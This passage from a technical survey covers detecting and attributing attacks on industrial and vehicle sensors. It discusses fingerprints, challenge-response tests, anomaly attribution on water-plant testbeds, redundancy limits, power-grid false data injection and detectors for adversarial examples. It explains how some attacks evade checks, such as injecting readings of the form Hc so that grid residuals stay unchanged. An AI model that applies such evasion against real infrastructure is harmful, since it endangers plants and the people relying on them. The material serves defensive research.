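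The fingerprints lasted through six months of measurements. When Ahmed and colleagues moved the level sensors to other tanks, the fingerprints stayed with the sensors, which suggests that the pattern belongs mainly to the sensor. The researchers still recommend retraining after each maintenance cycle because sensors wear.

These methods have practical limits. Two minutes is a long time for a drone, and the method for level sensors needs still water. The classifier also distinguished only among sensors in its training data, which would not include an attacker's replacement.

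The fingerprint can reveal a replaced or swapped sensor, as well as false data inserted on the network if the insertion changes the noise. Ahmed and colleagues also sent false echoes to ultrasonic sensors. Their classifier, which had trained on examples of this attack, detected it with at least 99% accuracy because the echoes came from a different transmitter. A replay defeats the fingerprint because it reproduces the noise along with the readings. An attacker can also defeat the fingerprint by learning the noise and adding it to false data.

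### Testing the sensor with a random challenge

Challenge-response tests rely on the fact that a replayed recording can't contain the response to a challenge the system has only just issued. They suit active sensors, such as radar and LiDAR, which send out a signal and measure what comes back. Passive sensors, such as thermometers, only receive.

*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) applies challenge-response authentication to the magnetic sensors that measure a car's wheel speed. Its system, PyCRA, switches off the sensor's own magnetic field at random moments. The returning signal should then die away, so any signal beyond the expected decay comes from another source. An attacker can switch off too, but must first detect that the sensor's field is off, and the attacker's transmitter also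 takes time to stop.

The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade. In one example, it took 35 milliseconds and the attacker's took only 2, so the fading genuine signal could have hidden the false one. PyCRA predicts the normal decay from a model of the sensor and subtracts it, which again leaves a residual, but for a single sensor.

In the experiments, PyCRA could reliably detect an attacker who took 500 to 700 microseconds to stop. When it sampled the signal three times as fast, it could detect one who took 100 to 200 microseconds. Shoukry and colleagues found that commercially available coils strong enough for the attack took much longer than 200 microseconds to stop. With delays of 10 to 15 milliseconds, PyCRA could also identify the false frequency in the signal and recover the true wheel speed. However, if temperature or age makes the sensor's model less accurate, the attacker becomes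 harder to detect.

LiDAR manufacturers already vary the timing of laser pulses. They introduced this to prevent interference from other LiDARs, but it can also hinder spoofing, according to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026). Random timing alone is weak protection, because an attacker who floods the receiver with rapid pulses will produce some with the right spacing by chance.

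Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, therefore vary the strength of the pulses too. Each measurement uses a pair of pulses with a random interval Δt and a random ratio of strengths r. The receiver accepts a pair of echoes only if

|measured interval − Δt| ≤ τ and |measured ratio − r| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are small tolerances. Distance weakens both pulses equally, so a genuine echo keeps its ratio. In a test with a pedestrian 40 m away, a flood of false pulses spoiled every measurement without this check, while 73% survived with it. Nonaka and colleagues applied the strength check afterwards, to data from two scans at different laser strengths, so the chip has yet to do it live. An attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses would need a separate defence.

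Challenges can also test sensors across a whole plant. Ahmed, Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Time Constant*, open a water valve after a random delay and check that the delay appears in the sensor readings. If a flow meter shows the delay and a level sensor downstream does not, we would naturally suspect the level sensor's data.

### Which attacks each method can see

| Attack route | Motion model | Noise fingerprint | Random challenge |
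|---|---|---|---|
| Signal injected into the sensor | If the readings break the predicted motion | If the signal alters the noise | If the attacker reacts too slowly |
| Sensor replaced or swapped | If the readings break the predicted motion | Yes | Not if the new sensor responds normally |
| False data inserted after the sensor | If the readings break the predicted motion | Unless the attacker copies the noise | If the data should show the challenge but do not |
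| Old readings replayed | If the vehicle is now moving differently | No | If the data should show the challenge but do not |
| Object placed in the scene | Rarely | No | No |

An altered traffic cone can pass all three tests. The camera and LiDAR that record it are genuine, so their noise is normal. The laser pulses bounce off the cone and return with the right interval and ratio. A model of the car's motion does not predict what should be standing in the road. Shoukry and colleagues explicitly assume that the object the sensor measures is trustworthy, because they considered altering the surroundings impractical and hard to conceal. That is reasonable for a wheel inside a car but not for a public road, where anyone can put down a cone.

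## Can explaining an alarm name the manipulated sensor?

A drone's flight follows a few known equations, but the operators of a water-treatment plant may have no reliable model of how its dozens of pumps, valves, tanks and chemical sensors interact. Instead, they can train a neural network on records of normal operation to predict the plant's next readings from recent ones. The system raises an alarm if the total prediction error exceeds a threshold.

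The alarm applies to the whole plant, so the operators have to find its source. They can rank the plant's components with an attribution method and inspect the highest scorers first. The components include actuators, such as pumps and valves, because an attacker on the plant's network can falsify their values too. This attacker usually wants to mislead the plant's controllers rather than the neural network, for instance to make a tank overflow, but the operators still have to work out which values are false.

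### Three ways to rank the suspects

Imagine a tank whose outflow rises and falls with its water level. Both readings are in standard deviations above their average, so 0 is average and the two normally agree. The model predicts that

- the next level equals the last level
- the next outflow equals 0.8 × the last level + 0.2 × the last outflow

The true level and outflow are both 1, but an attacker has been reporting a level of 3 for some time. The model predicts a level of 3, which matches the false reading. It predicts an outflow of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, but the flow meter correctly reports 1. The squared errors are 0 for the level and 1.6² = 2.56 for the outflow.

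Ranking by raw error therefore puts the unmanipulated flow meter first. A gradient method instead measures how steeply the total error rises with each input and multiplies that slope by the input's value. The slope is 2 × 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.56 for the level and 2 × 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.64 for the outflow. A replacement method replaces one component's readings with normal ones, here the average of 0, and records how far the total error falls.

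| Component | Reading | Raw error | Gradient score | Fall in error after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor (attacked) | 3 | 0 | 7.68 | 1.92 |
| Flow meter (honest) | 1 | 2.56 | 0.64 | −3.20 |

These scores measure different things, though papers often treat them as measures of the same thing. Raw error finds the component that looks most abnormal, while gradient and replacement scores find the input that most influenced the alarm. The operators want to find the component that the attacker manipulated. In this case, that component is also the most influential input, but an unmanipulated reading far from its average can get a high gradient score too, because the method multiplies the gradient by the reading.

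The best method can also change during an attack. When the false level first jumped from 1 to 3, the model was still predicting 1, so the raw errors were 4 for the level and 0 for the outflow. Only then did the manipulated sensor have the larger raw error.

### How a control loop spreads an attack

The tank example has no controller. In a real plant, controllers act on false readings, and this changes the physical conditions that honest sensors measure. Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues (2026), in *From Graphs to Gradients*, describe such an attack on SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working plant in Singapore with 51 sensors and actuators in six stages:

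1. The attacker fixes the first tank's level reading at a low value.
2. The controller keeps the inflow pump running and the outlet valve closed.
3. The tank overflows while the operators' screen shows normal readings.
4. Sensors in later stages register the consequences.

The attacker has not touched the pump, the valve or the later sensors, but their values may all differ from the model's predictions. The frozen level reading, however, is easy to predict.

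*Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) reports a similar delay in recorded data from SWaT. (ICS stands for industrial control systems.) The attack raised the reading of a chemical sensor, AIT504, which made the plant shut down its reverse-osmosis stage. The sensor's own prediction error was too small to trigger the alarm, which came more than 100 seconds later, after other components had reacted. By then, many components the attack had not manipulated also looked abnormal.

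Links between components can also help identify the manipulated sensor. *SRLR* (2025), a method that reconstructs the controllers' rules from data, uses the normal relationship between a valve and a pressure sensor in SWaT. A false pressure reading breaks that relationship. Some sensors have no such link to an actuator, so a detector must rely on other evidence, such as whether the reading is within its valid range.

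### How often was the top suspect right?

Earlier researchers had reported good results from raw error. One pair found the manipulated components in eight of ten SWaT attacks by looking at the few largest errors, but the dataset contains 32 attacks. Fung and colleagues tested attribution on 156 manipulations, counting each component separately when an attack falsified several. They took 43 from SWaT and 24 from WADI, a water-distribution testbed, where the operators had staged the attacks. They created the other 89 in a simulated chemical plant by altering one sensor or actuator at a time by two, three or five standard deviations.

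They compared five detectors. AR and PASAD are statistical methods that model each component separately. The other three are neural networks, one convolutional (CNN) and two recurrent (GRU and LSTM), which predict all the components together from the last 50 readings. The table shows where the manipulated component ranked by raw error when the alarm sounded. The average rank is its place in that ranking divided by the number of components, so lower is better and a random order would average about 0.5.

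| Detector | Manipulations detected | Ranked first | In top five | In top ten | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

In a plant with 51 components, an average rank of 0.141 would be about seventh place. The percentages also exclude manipulations that the detector missed. The CNN's top-ranked component was the manipulated one 40 times, which is 39% of the manipulations the CNN detected but only 26% of all 156.

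AR and PASAD detected the most manipulations but were the worst at tracing them to their source. Fung and colleagues suggest that this is because these detectors ignore the relationships between components. When a pump that has not been manipulated responds to a false level reading, a model that uses only the pump's data cannot link the pump's behaviour to that reading.

### More elaborate methods did worse at the alarm

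Fung and colleagues also adapted eight attribution methods from other areas of machine learning. They first tried them on artificial inputs in which one altered reading was the only source of error. Three methods did best, and they usually placed the altered reading much higher than raw error did:

- **Saliency map:** the gradient score from the tank example.
- **SHAP:** changes the inputs many times and divides the credit for the output among them, averaging over different combinations.
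- **LEMNA:** also changes the inputs many times, then fits a simpler model to the results.

SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which other researchers used on the digit and wearable data, did worse than the plain saliency map. Fung and colleagues suggest that random noise helps less in a precisely controlled process than in images, and that no single baseline represents a plant's normal behaviour.

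The advantage disappeared on the attacks themselves. When the alarm sounded, the three methods had average ranks between 0.19 and 0.26, and raw error did better with all three neural networks. SHAP and LEMNA were also handicapped because they explain only one output at a time. Fung and colleagues therefore applied them to the component with the largest error, which might be an unmanipulated one reacting to the attack.

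Much of the difficulty came from timing. The next table gives average ranks for the CNN, grouped by the delay between the start of the attack and the alarm.

| Delay before alarm | Manipulations | Raw error | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 seconds | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50–99 seconds | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| 100 seconds or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

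Although an early alarm helps the plant, it makes attribution harder because most of the 50 readings in the input still predate the attack. Fung and colleagues also blame late alarms for poor attribution, since the attack's effects have had time to spread. Their figures support this for the saliency map and SHAP, but raw error and LEMNA did very well after late alarms. Each row of the table covers different attacks, so it cannot show how a ranking changes during one attack. When they followed the same attacks over 150 seconds, raw error was accurate at first but got worse, while the saliency map and LEMNA improved, much as in the tank example.

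They then assumed the attack's starting time was known and gave each method the 50 readings from that moment on. LEMNA's average rank improved from 0.246 to 0.112 with the CNN and from 0.242 to 0.083 with the GRU. It worked about equally well on attacks that the CNN had missed, with an average rank of 0.106, while raw error did worse on those, at 0.334. Operators don't know the starting time during an attack, but investigators could try different times afterwards on the plant's stored data.

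### Attack size and component type

Larger manipulations were easier to trace with every method, even when the input started at the right moment. The type of component also mattered. With the CNN, LEMNA had an average rank of 0.034 for actuators with continuous settings, 0.085 for sensors, and 0.291 for actuators with a few fixed states, such as a valve that is either open or closed. Fung and colleagues think the methods do worse on these actuators because they treat the fixed states as ordinary numbers. Raw error was much better on sensors, at 0.162, than on either type of actuator, at 0.306 and 0.330.

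Attacks on several components at once raised LEMNA's average rank from 0.070 to 0.252. In the simulated plant, Fung and colleagues also compared a sensor reading that jumped to a false value with one that climbed to it slowly. The CNN took an average of 200 seconds to detect the jump and 1,232 seconds to detect the climb. LEMNA's average rank rose from 0.117 for the jump to 0.551 for the climb, which is no better than chance, while the average rank for raw error rose only from 0.075 to 0.147. This comparison covers only five sensors, and although slow changes are stealthier, Fung and colleagues did not design them to defeat a particular attribution method.

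Because the methods had different weaknesses, averaging them helped. For each component, the combined score is

raw error + β × (saliency map + LEMNA)

with each part first put on a common scale. For sensors β is 1, and for actuators it is higher because raw error is less useful there. The best setting for actuators was about 2.5, with scores computed 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. The combination beat every individual method, even without knowledge of when the attack began.

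Fung and colleagues also asked seven people who worked with industrial control systems to rate the usefulness of a list of ten suspects on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.29 if the list omitted the manipulated component 5% of the time, and 2.86 if it did so 20% of the time, which is roughly what the combined method achieved on SWaT. Even a correct list would not establish whether an attack was the cause. In a simulated oilfield, *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) labelled 58% of attacks as faults or environmental effects when the alarm sounded.

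### Scoring pairs of components

A running pump is normal, and so is a flow meter that reads zero, but the two together are suspicious. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, look for such combinations with a factorisation machine, a model originally developed for recommending products:

output = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩xᵢxⱼ

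The weight wᵢ measures the effect of component i alone, and ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ measures the joint effect of components i and j. After an alarm, the method adds small random changes to the input, records how the detector responds, and fits this formula to the results. A component's score combines its own weight with its joint effects.

The factorisation machine did best on SWaT attacks that falsified several components. It ranked a manipulated component first 25% of the time, compared with 10% for SHAP and LEMNA, and its average rank, where lower is better, was 0.154, compared with 0.189 for SHAP. But the detector had caught only eight such attacks. Over all the detected SWaT attacks, the factorisation machine did worse than SHAP, with an average rank of 0.341 compared with 0.291, and both ranked the right component first less than 7% of the time. On WADI attacks that falsified one component, SHAP ranked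 that component first in 71% of cases and the best version of the factorisation machine did so in 56%.

Two readings can have a strong joint effect without both being false. In one attack on two chemical sensors, AIT402 and AIT502, the method correctly gave both sensors high weights and found a strong link between them. It also gave a high weight to FIT201, a flow meter the attacker had not manipulated. Avdalović and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the method, and they name stealthier attacks as future work.

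### Replacing a reading with one that fits the moment

In the tank example, replacing the true outflow with its average made the total error larger, because an average outflow fits a high level even less well. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, avoid such unrealistic combinations. To test a component, their method searches the normal records for the three periods in which the other components looked most as they do now. It then borrows the component's readings from those periods and averages the falls in the alarm score:

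score of component j = average of [f(W) − f(W with j's readings replaced)]

Here W is the current window of readings and f is the detector's alarm score. The method compresses windows before comparing them, using either a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that learns a short code for each window, or UMAP, an algorithm that keeps similar windows close together.

On SWaT, the three top-ranked components included an average of 54% of the manipulated ones with the VAE and 48% with UMAP. The best earlier method they tested reached 39%. The averages hide large differences between the 36 attacks with published results:

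| Version | All manipulated components in top three | Some of them | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 17 attacks | 5 | 14 |
| UMAP | 13 attacks | 9 | 14 |

In ten attacks, neither version ranked any manipulated component in the top three. Scores varied even among the successes. The VAE version gave the flow meter FIT401 89% of the total score in one attack on that meter and only 10% in another, so an operator would have strong evidence against FIT401 in the first case and weak evidence in the second.

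Good detection did not ensure good identification. Mishra and colleagues tried the method with five detectors. The detectors' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 0.93 and 0.98, but the share of manipulated components in the top three was between 40% and 57%.

Mishra and colleagues also applied the method to a working blast furnace. Process engineers agreed with the identified group of sensors in nearly all the anomalies they checked, but the paper gives no count. The paper's artificial anomalies included drifts, spikes and dead sensors, but not false readings from an attacker who knew the method and wanted to distort the ranking.

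Realistic replacements cannot always identify the manipulated sensor. With only the tank's two readings, the method would replace the false level with 1 to match the outflow, or the true outflow with 3 to match the level. Either change removes the whole error, so the two readings rank equally.

### Treating an unlikely state as a high-energy one

Evangelatos and colleagues use a model based on statistical physics that gives each state of the plant an energy, which is low for normal combinations of readings and high for abnormal ones. A component's basic score is the slope of the energy with respect to its reading, or, if the component is either on or off, the difference in energy between those two states. Further scores account for the range of states the plant could be in and how strongly each component's effect depends on the others.

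If the energy of the tank is (level − outflow)², the slopes have the same size:

|2 × (3 − 1)| = 4 for the level and |−2 × (3 − 1)| = 4 for the outflow

The earlier tie breaks if we add an unmanipulated pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank, which reads 1, and a term (level − pressure)². The score for the level rises to 8, while outflow and pressure score 4 each, because the false level reading now conflicts with both correct readings, which conflict only with it.

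On SWaT, Evangelatos and colleagues report that their top-ranked component was almost always a true cause once the model included enough of the plant's variables. However, a measure covering the whole ranking got worse as they added variables. GNNExplainer, the method they compared theirs with, was almost never right. This comparison is weak because GNNExplainer explains a graph neural network's predictions rather than the plant's behaviour, and they did not compare their method with raw error, SHAP or LEMNA. They tested robustness with random noise, not with an attacker who knew the energy function.

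The energy function also has no causal direction, so it can show that a level reading and a pump state are an unlikely combination, but not which of them caused it. Evangelatos and colleagues explain the overflow using the control rules and the order of events.

### Following cause and effect

*Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems* (Homaei, Tarif and colleagues, 2025) estimates a directed graph of which components affect which, then compares each reading with the value its direct causes would normally produce. If an unmanipulated pump runs because a false level reading made the controller start it, the pump is behaving as expected and gets a low anomaly score. An unmanipulated flow meter could still get a high score if the graph predicts its reading from the false level.

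They report that their top-ranked sensor was the correct one 78% of the time across three industrial datasets, compared with 45% for SHAP. In a separate test on six stealthy SWaT attacks, attribution accuracy was 68%. These attacks changed readings slowly, but the attacker did not adapt them to the graph.

The 78% is hard to compare with the other results. Avdalović and colleagues found that SHAP ranked the right component first only 6% of the time on SWaT, and in the tests by Mishra and colleagues, a version of SHAP placed only 5.5% of manipulated components in the top three. The studies use different detectors, explain the alarm at different moments and count attacks differently. They may also differ on which component was manipulated. Homaei and colleagues describe SWaT's attack 1 as an attack on the level sensor LIT101, while Mishra and colleagues list the valve MV101 as the manipulated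 component. Unless the two papers number the attacks differently, a method that named the valve would be correct by Mishra and colleagues' list but wrong by Homaei and colleagues' description.

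## How much redundancy does identification need?

If a plant records only a tank's level and outflow, a false level reading can explain the data as well as a false outflow reading, so no attribution method can determine which one is false. Whether this ambiguity can arise depends on how many sensors there are, what they measure and how many the attacker controls.

### Identical sensors

Suppose two noise-free thermometers measure the temperature of one room. If they read 20 and 30, at least one is wrong, but the operator can't tell which from the readings. A third thermometer that reads 20 shows that the 30 is wrong only if the attacker controls at most one of the three. If the room is at 30 degrees, an attacker who controls two thermometers can set both to 20, and the operator will conclude that the correct one is wrong.

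Let s be the largest number of sensors that the attacker might control. Detecting an attack requires s + 1 sensors. The attacker can't control all of them, so any false reading will conflict with at least one correct reading. With only s sensors, the attacker could control them all and make them all report the same false temperature.

Identification takes 2s + 1 sensors. At least s + 1 of them are honest and agree on the true temperature, while at most s can agree on a false one. Any reading shared by s + 1 sensors must therefore be true, and every sensor that differs from it has been attacked. With only 2s sensors, the attacker can force a tie in which s sensors read 20 and s read 30.

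| Most sensors the attacker might control | Sensors needed to detect | Sensors needed to identify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |

The operator has to choose s in advance, because readings of 20, 20 and 30 look the same whether the attacker controls one thermometer or two. Sensors in the same risk group count as one, so three thermometers connected to one computer offer no protection against an intruder on that computer. Broken sensors count towards s too, because the argument does not depend on why a reading is wrong. One attack and one fault are therefore too many for three thermometers. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, note that redundant sensors help to isolate a fault or attack provided the attacker does not reach all of them at once. But identification is guaranteed only if most of the sensors are neither attacked nor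 broken.

### Sensors that measure different things

Now take two water tanks that hold 4 and 3 cubic metres. Each has a gauge, and a scale under both measures the total, so the three sensors should read 4, 3 and 7. An attacker raises the first gauge to 5. Since 5 + 3 is not 7, the operator knows that something is wrong, but three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Tank 1 | Tank 2 | Correct reading of the false sensor |
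|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge 1 is false | 4 | 3 | 4, not 5 |
| Gauge 2 is false | 5 | 2 | 2, not 3 |
| The scale is false | 5 | 3 | 8, not 7 |

Three thermometers would be enough to identify one attacked sensor, but three sensors are not enough here because they have to determine two unknown quantities instead of one.

With a fourth sensor, we can tell which sensor is false. Suppose it measures how much more water the first tank holds than the second, and correctly reads 1. A total of 7 and a difference of 1 mean that the tanks hold 4 and 3, which agrees with gauge 2 and leaves gauge 1 as the only false sensor. If gauge 2 were false instead, the first tank would hold 5 and the second 2, and the difference would be 3.

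A system's state is the list of unknown quantities that the sensors help to determine. Let d be the smallest number of sensors that would read differently in two different possible states. The general rule is that the operator can always detect an attack on s sensors if d is greater than s, and can always identify the attacked sensors if d is greater than 2s.

If two states differ in only s sensors, an attacker who controls those sensors can make the readings of one state match those of the other, and nothing will look wrong. If they differ in 2s sensors, an attacker can change half of those to match the other state. The resulting readings differ from each state's in s sensors, so an attack on the other half, starting from the other state, would explain them just as well.

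For three thermometers, d is 3. For the tanks with three sensors, d is only 2, because moving from (4, 3) to (5, 3) changes just gauge 1 and the scale. The fourth sensor raises d to 3, which is enough to identify one attacked sensor but not two. If the attacker sets the two gauges to 5 and 4, the readings are 5, 4, 7 and 1. An operator who expects at most one false sensor will conclude that the tanks hold 5 and 4 and that the scale is broken.

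Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved the rule for recovering the state of a linear system, whose state changes by x(t+1) = Ax(t) and whose honest readings are Cx(t). The matrix A moves the state forward by one time step, and C turns a state into readings. In such a system, the difference between two sets of readings depends only on z, the difference between the two states. The operator can recover the state from T rounds of readings, despite any attack on q sensors, exactly when every nonzero z satisfies

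|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q

Here supp lists the sensors with a nonzero value, so the left side counts the sensors in which the difference z ever appears. In the exponent, T − 1 is the number of time steps since the first round. Recovering the state also identifies the attacked sensors, because the operator can then calculate what each sensor should have read. More generally, *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) shows that for linear systems, the conditions for identifying the attack and for recovering the state are equivalent.

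*On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) states the rule in terms of removing sensors. A system can detect attacks on q sensors exactly when the remaining sensors still determine its state after any q are removed. It can correct attacks on q sensors exactly when it can detect attacks on 2q. The feature-removable model also removes sensors to look for an attacked device, but it uses a trained network instead of exact equations.

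### Undetectable and unidentifiable attacks

An attacker may also tamper with the plant itself, for instance by secretly draining a tank. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) covers both such attacks and false readings. It defines an attack as undetectable if the same readings could occur in normal operation, and as unidentifiable if the same readings could come from an attack on a different set of components, no larger than the set actually attacked. Every undetectable attack is therefore unidentifiable, but the operator can often detect an unidentifiable one, as with the first three sensors on the tanks.

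Their theorem has the same factor of two. An unidentifiable attack on k components exists exactly when an undetectable attack on at most 2k components exists. To be sure of identifying k attacked components, an operator must therefore rule out undetectable attacks on every set of up to 2k components.

Pasqualetti and colleagues also prove a limit on random challenges. In a linear system, the effects of the challenge and the attack add up, so an attacker who adds a suitable error to the true reading can leave the response intact without knowing the challenge. Random challenges still detect a replayed recording. The theorem assumes an attacker who knows the full state at all times and has unlimited computing power, and it does not model the reaction time that PyCRA relies on.

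### What repeated readings add

A single position sensor also reveals speed if it takes two readings a second apart. Repeated readings can therefore make different kinds of sensors almost as good as identical ones. Fawzi and colleagues show that for almost all linear systems, 2s + 1 sensors are enough to withstand attacks on s of them, provided the operator uses as many rounds of readings as there are state variables. More data cannot reduce the number of sensors needed because, as *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) explains, recovery is impossible once the attacker controls half the sensors or more.

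"Almost all" means that a system with randomly chosen numbers in A and C would qualify. Engineers do not choose those numbers at random, so real systems can easily be exceptions. Consider a vehicle with a GPS receiver and four wheel-speed sensors, whose state is its position and speed. Two states that differ by 5 metres in position but not in speed produce the same wheel-speed readings forever. Only the GPS readings differ, so d is 1. Even with five sensors, an attacker who controls the GPS from the start can add a constant 5 metres to its readings without being detected. More wheel-speed sensors would not help, but two more independent position sensors would raise d to 3.

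The theorem allows any starting state. An operator who already knows the vehicle's position can do better, because the GPS reading will jump when the offset begins and the wheels will show no matching movement. Fawzi and colleagues mention that prior knowledge of the starting state could narrow the possibilities, but they do not pursue the idea.

A controller can improve a poor system, because feedback changes how the plant evolves and therefore which sensors register a difference between two states. If the plant's input can steer the whole state, a suitable feedback rule brings the system to the 2s + 1 limit, and the designer can choose almost freely how quickly disturbances die away. The controller needs true readings, so the result suits a plant whose local controller has secure wiring but whose sensors send data to a distant control room over links that an attacker can reach.

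### Searching for the attacked sensors

Enough redundancy guarantees that the readings have only one explanation with at most s false sensors, but the operator still has to find it. Ideally, the operator would find the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings. This problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

Lee and colleagues reduce the search by assuming a limit on how many sensors are attacked. With 20 sensors and at most two attacked, they need to test 190 combinations, compared with about a million if they searched every subset. This works well when the limit is small, but the number of combinations grows quickly as the limit rises.

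Fawzi and colleagues instead minimise the total size of the errors, which a computer can do efficiently. With three thermometers, this gives the middle reading. This method needs more redundancy than the ideal one, as the example of two tanks with four sensors shows. Suppose the attacker raises the scale's reading by 2, so the four readings are 4, 3, 9 and 1.

| Explanation | False sensors | Total size of errors |
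|---|---|---|
| Tanks hold 4 and 3 | Scale | 2 |
| Tanks hold 5 and 4 | Gauges 1 and 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Counting false sensors identifies the right explanation, but adding up the errors produces a tie. This shortcut works only under the stricter condition that no group of s sensors accounts for half or more of the total difference between the readings of any two states.

Noise also makes the rule less exact. If unattacked gauges can be wrong by 0.1, the operator cannot tell a false offset of 0.05 from ordinary error. Lee and colleagues prove that an attack that stays below their alarm threshold can shift the estimated state only by a limited amount, in proportion to the noise, so the system can keep its estimate close to the truth without identifying every attacked sensor. The limit is loose, however, if the sensors that remain after an attack determine the state only weakly.

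### False readings with a normal residual

Power companies face this problem on a large scale. A control centre uses readings from many meters to estimate the state of the grid, mainly the voltage angles at its junctions. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) showed how an attacker can move the estimate without changing the residual that the control centre checks.

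The simplified model of the grid is z = Hx + e, where z is the list of meter readings, x is the state, e is the noise, and H has the same role as C above. The control centre uses weighted least squares to find the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then raises an alarm if the size of the residual z − Hx̂ exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the attacker chooses any change of state c and adds a = Hc to the readings. These are the changes that honest meters would have shown if the state really had moved by c. The estimator is linear, and it turns Hc back into exactly c, so the new estimate is x̂ + c. The new residual is

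(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel, so the residual is the same as before. Any reading that would have passed the check without the attack still passes it.

The two tanks with gauges and a scale, now with some noise, show how this attack differs from a careless one. To make the first tank seem to hold one cubic metre more, the attacker chooses c = (1, 0). Then Hc = (1, 0, 1), so the attacker must raise the readings of both gauge 1 and the scale by 1.

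| | Readings | Estimated state | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.1, 3.0, 7.4 | 4.2, 3.1 | −0.1, −0.1, 0.1 |
| Gauge 1 raised by 1 | 5.1, 3.0, 7.4 | 4.87, 2.77 | 0.23, 0.23, −0.23 |
| Gauge 1 and scale raised by 1 | 5.1, 3.0, 8.4 | 5.2, 3.1 | −0.1, −0.1, 0.1 |

Raising gauge 1 alone more than doubles the residuals and could trigger an alarm. But all three residuals have the same size, so they cannot be used to tell which sensor is false. Raising both sensors leaves every residual unchanged.

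The usual way to remove bad readings from a grid is to discard the one with the largest normalised residual and estimate the state again. Liu and colleagues note that this works for unrelated errors, but that several related errors can give an accurate meter the largest residual. Engineers have developed better methods for choosing which readings to discard, but these still rely on the residual to detect that something is wrong, so a change of the form Hc never triggers them.

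The number of meters matters less than how they are arranged. If a grid has m meters and n state variables, an attacker who controls any set of more than m − n meters can always construct such an attack. In one standard test grid, with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, this guarantee requires control of more than 800 meters. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker who can choose the meters usually needs only ten to put a chosen error into a chosen state variable. Most entries of H are zero, so changing one variable affects only a few meter readings.

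An attacker who does not need to cause a particular error has to change only four meters, and an ordinary computer found such an attack in about 110 milliseconds. The factor-of-two rule implies that an attacker could change two of those four meters and produce readings that an attack on the other two would explain equally well. The control centre therefore cannot be sure of identifying even two attacked meters out of 1,122, although Liu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

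Carrying out such an attack is harder than calculating it. The attacker needs to know H, which changes whenever the company switches equipment on or off, and must reach meters that are often behind fences. The linear model also becomes less accurate for large grids, and an experienced operator may notice an implausible state. However, the attacker does not have to match Hc perfectly, because small errors stay below the alarm threshold.

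### A similar rule for classifiers

An activity recogniser has no matrix H, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves a related result for classifiers in general. Its detector is a classifier that can also reject inputs. The detector is robust at distance ε on a clean input x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered input within ε of x.

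Given such a detector, we can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at half the distance. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier copies the detector's label. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches within ε/2 for an input that the detector accepts and copies the label of that input.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Let x̂ be an altered input within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is also within ε of x.
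2. If the detector rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.
3. Whatever accepted input the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, so it is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x. The detector is robust at that distance, so the label is correct.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. Both constructions are inefficient, because searching every input near x̂ is impractical when the detector is a neural network, but neither needs more training data. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data seems to limit the robustness of classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does, so a very robust detector should be as surprising as the classifier it implies.

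Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best then known. One detector for small photographs reportedly had a robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9, which implies an equally accurate classifier at a distance of 1.45. The best classifier then had 30% accuracy at that distance. He does not treat this as proof that the detectors fail, but most of their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several.

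Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem much better. A classifier with 39% guaranteed accuracy at one distance implies a detector with the same guaranteed accuracy at twice that distance. The most comparable published detector reached 37%.

### Counting changed sensors

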